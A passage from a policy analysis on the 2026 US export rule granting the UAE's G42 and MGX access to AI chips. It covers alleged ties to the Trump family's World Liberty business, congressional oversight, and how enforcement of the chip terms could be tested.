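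To get the tokens, MGX had to deposit $2 billion with World Liberty, which invests such deposits in short-term US government debt, DL News reported. At an assumed interest rate of 4%, the deposit would earn World Liberty $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in circulation, in addition to the publicity it got from the deal.

The second transaction is the reported purchase of a secret stake in World Liberty itself. The Wall Street Journal revealed in January 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, was behind it. Senator Elizabeth Warren puts the stake at 49% in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026). She says President Trump made $263 million in connection with the deal, a figure CNBC traces to his financial disclosure. In a later letter to Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee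 (2026), she writes that the Emirati investors reportedly put in half a billion dollars and took board seats.

Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy, is a more direct link between the business and the chip negotiations. He co-founded World Liberty and helped arrange the 2025 chip deal, according to DL News. At the House hearing on 14 July 2026, the Democrat Bill Keating asked Kessler whether he had discussed the UAE chip controls with Witkoff, and Kessler declined to comment.

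Warren calls the July 2026 rule corrupt. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic member of the House, said, "It smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme" (The Jerusalem Post, *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*). The White House denies any conflict of interest and says the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The trust may keep him out of daily decisions, but he still knows that his family owns the business, and his children keep their own interest in it.

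The Commerce Department has defended the rule as a reward for a defence partner, and Core42 has defended it on security grounds.

### What the timing shows and what would prove a bargain

The campus announcement came two weeks after MGX's plan to use USD1 became public. The export rule, which includes a promise of favourable treatment for MGX, came after the reported investment in World Liberty. The administration thus made decisions worth billions to people who were doing business with the president's family, though the order of events does not show that the business caused the decisions.

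Some of the history fits poorly with a simple purchase of favours. In July 2025, two months after the campus announcement, American officials were still holding up the chips because of concerns about China, according to Middle East Eye. When Commerce approved chips for G42 that November, it treated the Saudi company Humain the same way, although Warren's charge does not involve Humain. A bargain could still have influenced the outcome, but it evidently did not get the chips delivered quickly.

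The official explanation accounts better for the date of the July rule. The war with Iran began in February 2026, the UAE helped the American campaign, and the upgrade followed within five months. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Jerusalem Post, reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had sought chips for years and approached the White House directly once the war began. This was ordinary lobbying by an ally with a strong case. The officials pointed to India, which gained better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016.

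It explains the content less well. Help in a war is a good reason to sell the Emirati armed forces drones, but it is little evidence of whether G42 can guard a data centre, as Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out. The sentence about MGX, an investment fund, is the hardest to explain. BIS gave no specific reason for singling it out. The reason might be MGX's role in financing AI companies, but BIS could easily have said so.

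The administration ignored security warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department, according to three former officials and two other people cited in Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*. Warren adds that the UAE is the only member of its new, favoured country group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes. The International Trade Administration confirms that the UAE belongs to none of them, but notes that the country's control lists follow those of the regimes. The administration could have overruled its staff for corrupt reasons or made a legitimate decision to put the alliance first.

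Internal records could show whether the July terms were part of a bargain or were chosen for security reasons. The most useful would be drafts showing who added the MGX sentence, when, and what reason they gave. A message in which an official or an Emirati investor linked chips to World Liberty would be direct evidence of a bargain, as would testimony from someone present at such a conversation. A written security analysis that recommended the terms on their merits would be evidence against one. CNBC noted that nothing in the rule itself shows that the financial dealings influenced it, but the text would be unlikely to mention such influence even if there had been any.

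The conflict of interest could weaken enforcement even if nobody struck a bargain. An official who wanted to blacklist G42 would know that its chairman reportedly holds a large stake in the president's family business, and might hold back without being ordered to.

### Whether mutual investment helps

Emirati investment could make enforcement more effective, because the UAE has more to lose in a dispute, or less likely, because the United States does too. Either could happen, because the UAE's expected loss from cheating is the chance of punishment multiplied by the cost to the UAE:

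- Before the investment: 10% × $30 billion = $3 billion
- After it: 4% × $60 billion = $2.4 billion

In this invented example, investment doubles what the UAE stands to lose but makes Washington so reluctant to punish cheating that the UAE's expected loss from cheating falls. If the chance of punishment fell only to 6%, the expected loss would instead rise to $3.6 billion. The effect of investment on Washington's willingness to punish cheating therefore matters as much as the amount of money.

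BIS puts Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Any president would hesitate to endanger that over a few hundred missing chips. American companies would also lobby against a cut-off, since OpenAI and Oracle would be using the campus and Nvidia would lose a customer. The law firm Miller & Chevalier observes that Washington increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than primarily for national security. If Washington grants access to chips for diplomatic reasons, it may also overlook a breach for the same reasons.

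The war is some evidence on the other side. Just Security points out that the AI deals did not bind the United States to the Gulf's defence, and that the Gulf states had to cope with the consequences of an American-led war. Emirati money evidently doesn't give Abu Dhabi a veto over American policy. But the Trump administration considered Iran a major threat, and it might not take the same risks over a cloud customer that used false documents.

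Washington is unlikely to cut off a gigawatt cluster for a first offence, and the UAE knows this. Smaller penalties are the most plausible solution. Pausing one shipment or suspending approval for one data centre would do little harm to either side, so the threat would be more believable. The July rule provides no such intermediate steps, but BIS could include them in a renewal of G42's approval.

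### Congress before and after the November 2026 elections

Democrats could ask questions about the partnership before the elections but could not compel answers by majority vote. In February 2026, Warren and three other senators sought a vote on a resolution condemning the chip sales and calling for their reversal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). There is no public sign that the Senate adopted it.

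In June, the senior Democrats on five Senate committees asked the Republican chairs for hearings on the World Liberty investment, as *US Senate Democrats Demand Hearings on $500mn Trump Family Crypto Deal* (2026) reports. On 5 August, Warren wrote to Lutnick to request any analysis of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence bodies might use G42's chips, and to ask whether the Defense, State and Energy departments had raised concerns. No public reply is known.

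In July, Warren went further and invoked a legal power to demand information about BIS's enforcement of chip controls on China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). The demand did not concern the Gulf, but a similar one might.

MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* reported in November that Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress after large gains in the elections. From January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to schedule hearings and issue subpoenas. Their first inquiries after the vote focused on China. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal are investigating whether $26 million in Nvidia contributions to Trump's projects influenced approval of chip sales to China, according to International Business Times UK's *Democrats Probe Whether Nvidia's $26M in Contributions to Trump's Projects Influenced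 Approval* (2026).

Congress will find it harder to legislate than to investigate. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January, and the president can veto new ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills in April 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Some chip measures may still pass as part of the annual defence act, but none of the measures known to be in that package is aimed at the Gulf.

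Congress passed a disclosure law in 2025. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) explains that it requires BIS to report each year on licensing and end-use checks, but only for companies on certain restricted lists. G42 is not on the Entity List, and it no longer needs licences that BIS could report. A useful amendment would require BIS to tell Congress how many chips each approved entity in the UAE receives and the result of every check. Congress could attach this requirement to BIS's budget, which the president wants to increase.

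### What a credible test would look like

A lack of fines against G42 would be little evidence of compliance unless BIS also showed that it was inspecting the company. Before G42's approval expires in April 2027, BIS could count the company's chips without notice, audit Core42's largest customers, and publish the results.

A modest violation would be a harder test. Suppose an audit found that Core42 had handed 20 servers to an unapproved Emirati company that later did business with China. BIS has a precedent in Exyte Management, a less well-connected company. Peters testified that BIS fined it $1.5 million for failing to prevent in-country transfers to blacklisted companies. If BIS publicly imposed a comparable penalty on Core42 and withheld new chips until the servers were returned, other recipients would have reason to take the terms seriously. A private warning letter would suggest that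 BIS applied the rules more leniently to G42.

Even if BIS finds no violation, the decision on extending G42's approval will provide some evidence of whether Washington will enforce the terms. Attaching published security duties and a right to unannounced inspections would show that Washington was still willing to bargain with its partner. If Washington extends the approval unconditionally while the president's family is still in business with G42's chairman, it will be much harder to believe that BIS would punish a later breach.
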